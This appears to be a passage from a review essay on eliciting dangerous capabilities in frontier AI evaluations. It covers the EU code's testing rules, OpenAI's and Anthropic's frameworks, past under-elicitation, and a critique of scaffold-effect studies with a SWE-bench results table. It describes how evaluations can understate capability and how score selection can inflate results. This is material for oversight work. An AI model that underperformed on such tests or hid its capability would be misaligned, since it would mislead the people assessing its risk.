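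Under the chapter, testing teams also need enough computation for long runs, parallel runs and reruns, and engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that artificially lower scores. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Teams should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to internal data such as activations and gradients. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company can't find suitable evaluators despite a proper search.

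These rules cover most of the procedure above, but they leave open the hardest judgments, such as how many scaffolds to try and when elicitation is sufficient. What counts as "state of the art" also changes over time, and the evidence from autumn 2026 suggests that it no longer automatically means more scaffolding. During development, companies may use lighter tests that don't have to meet these requirements, so a low score from such a test should carry less weight.

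The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers reported doing with the code's elicitation rule. It recorded measures such as flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and results that allow five attempts in tests on biological and other weapons. Such reports show which methods a company used, but it is harder to check whether the company used them well.

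### OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for tests that approximate everything the expected attacker could get from the model. The company tests with the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. If it plans to release the weights, testing should include fine-tuning, since attackers could fine-tune the model too.

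OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use, and reassesses its tests as techniques improve. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats this position and adds that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. This is a sensible way to allow for capability the tests didn't measure, but it makes the size of the safety margin important, and neither document gives a formula for it.

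In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and was still working on a framework to codify this. Tying safety documents to training would make sense if much of the remaining room for improvement lies in training.

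Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests. In version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company said it couldn't yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a risk threshold. In its recommendations for the industry, it instead calls for a "strong argument" that the model won't cause the harm in question. This lets testers adapt when a method goes out of date, but outsiders can no longer check a result against a rule fixed in advance. Anthropic has since updated the policy twice.

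Anthropic's earlier experience shows why under-elicitation needs attention. In an October 2024 entry on its page of updates to the policy (2026), the company acknowledged that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step. It considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team clarified in a comment on the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across.

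That argument works only while the distance is large. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. A weak scaffold that made no difference to the decision in 2024 could change it now.

### The case for disclosing the scaffold

Zhang and colleagues argue that no one should compare agents' scores without knowing the scaffold. They accept two designs for comparing models. A locked design runs every model in the same specified scaffold. A factorial design runs at least two models in at least two scaffolds and reports how much the model, the scaffold, and their combination each contribute.

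A proposed "Harness Card" would accompany every score and list the limits, test environment, tools, context handling, control loop, records kept, checks on the agent's work, and permissions. A reader comparing two scores could then at least see what had changed besides the model.

Their stronger claim is that, for leading models on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the model. To test it, they ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal scaffold had no retries or context compression. The improved scaffold added both and simplified the tools. The full scaffold also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state.

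| Model | Minimal (%) | Improved (%) | Full (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The full scaffold added 8.5 to 13 points. If 13% of outcomes flip between reruns, each score in the table has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so gains this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. This is evidence that checks and recovery can still help.

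The evidence that scaffolds affect scores more than models do is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the variance across scaffolds is 7.8 times the variance across models, but they deliberately chose models with similar scores and scaffolds that differed a lot. The average variance across models was 2.4 squared points, and random error alone would produce about 2.2. A pair of models switched order between scaffolds in six of nine comparisons, the most possible with three scaffolds, but three equally good models would produce six reversals by chance nearly half the time.

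The minimal scaffold may also have been a poor one. In mini-swe-agent, GPT-5.4 passed more than 78% of the full benchmark and Kimi K2.6 passed 76.2%. Both scores are well above what the models achieved here, even in the full scaffold. The 100 tasks may have been harder than average, and the 50-step limit may have ended useful runs, since mini-swe-agent allows 250 steps. In Dan and colleagues' larger comparison, the choice of model explained about nine times as much variation as the choice of scaffold.

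A scaffold effect of 3 points is enough to change the order of closely matched models, and readers can't allow for it without knowing which scaffolds the testers used. Zhang and colleagues cite SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. The Center for AI Safety got 51.4% for the same model in Terminus 2, another simple scaffold, so the choice of simple scaffold may account for more than half of that difference. Labels such as "standard" and "minimal" hide differences between simple scaffolds, but a full description would let another tester look for the cause.

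Current papers often omit the necessary details. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) describes cases where two papers report scores on the same benchmark from different scaffolds, and neither specifies which scaffold it used. Cost was the worst-reported item in the audit, which makes it hard to tell whether a higher score came from a better scaffold or a larger budget.

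A developer could try 12 scaffolds and publish a complete card for only the best one, and this selection could still inflate the score by about 3 points. The card should therefore state how many scaffolds the developer tried, which tasks it used to choose among them, and whether the published score comes from a fresh run.

Publishing the most effective scaffold for a test of dangerous abilities could help people who want to misuse those abilities. Developers can instead share the details with a regulator. The EU code lets a company show that its results are reproducible by securely giving the EU's AI Office its test code, data and elicitation methods.
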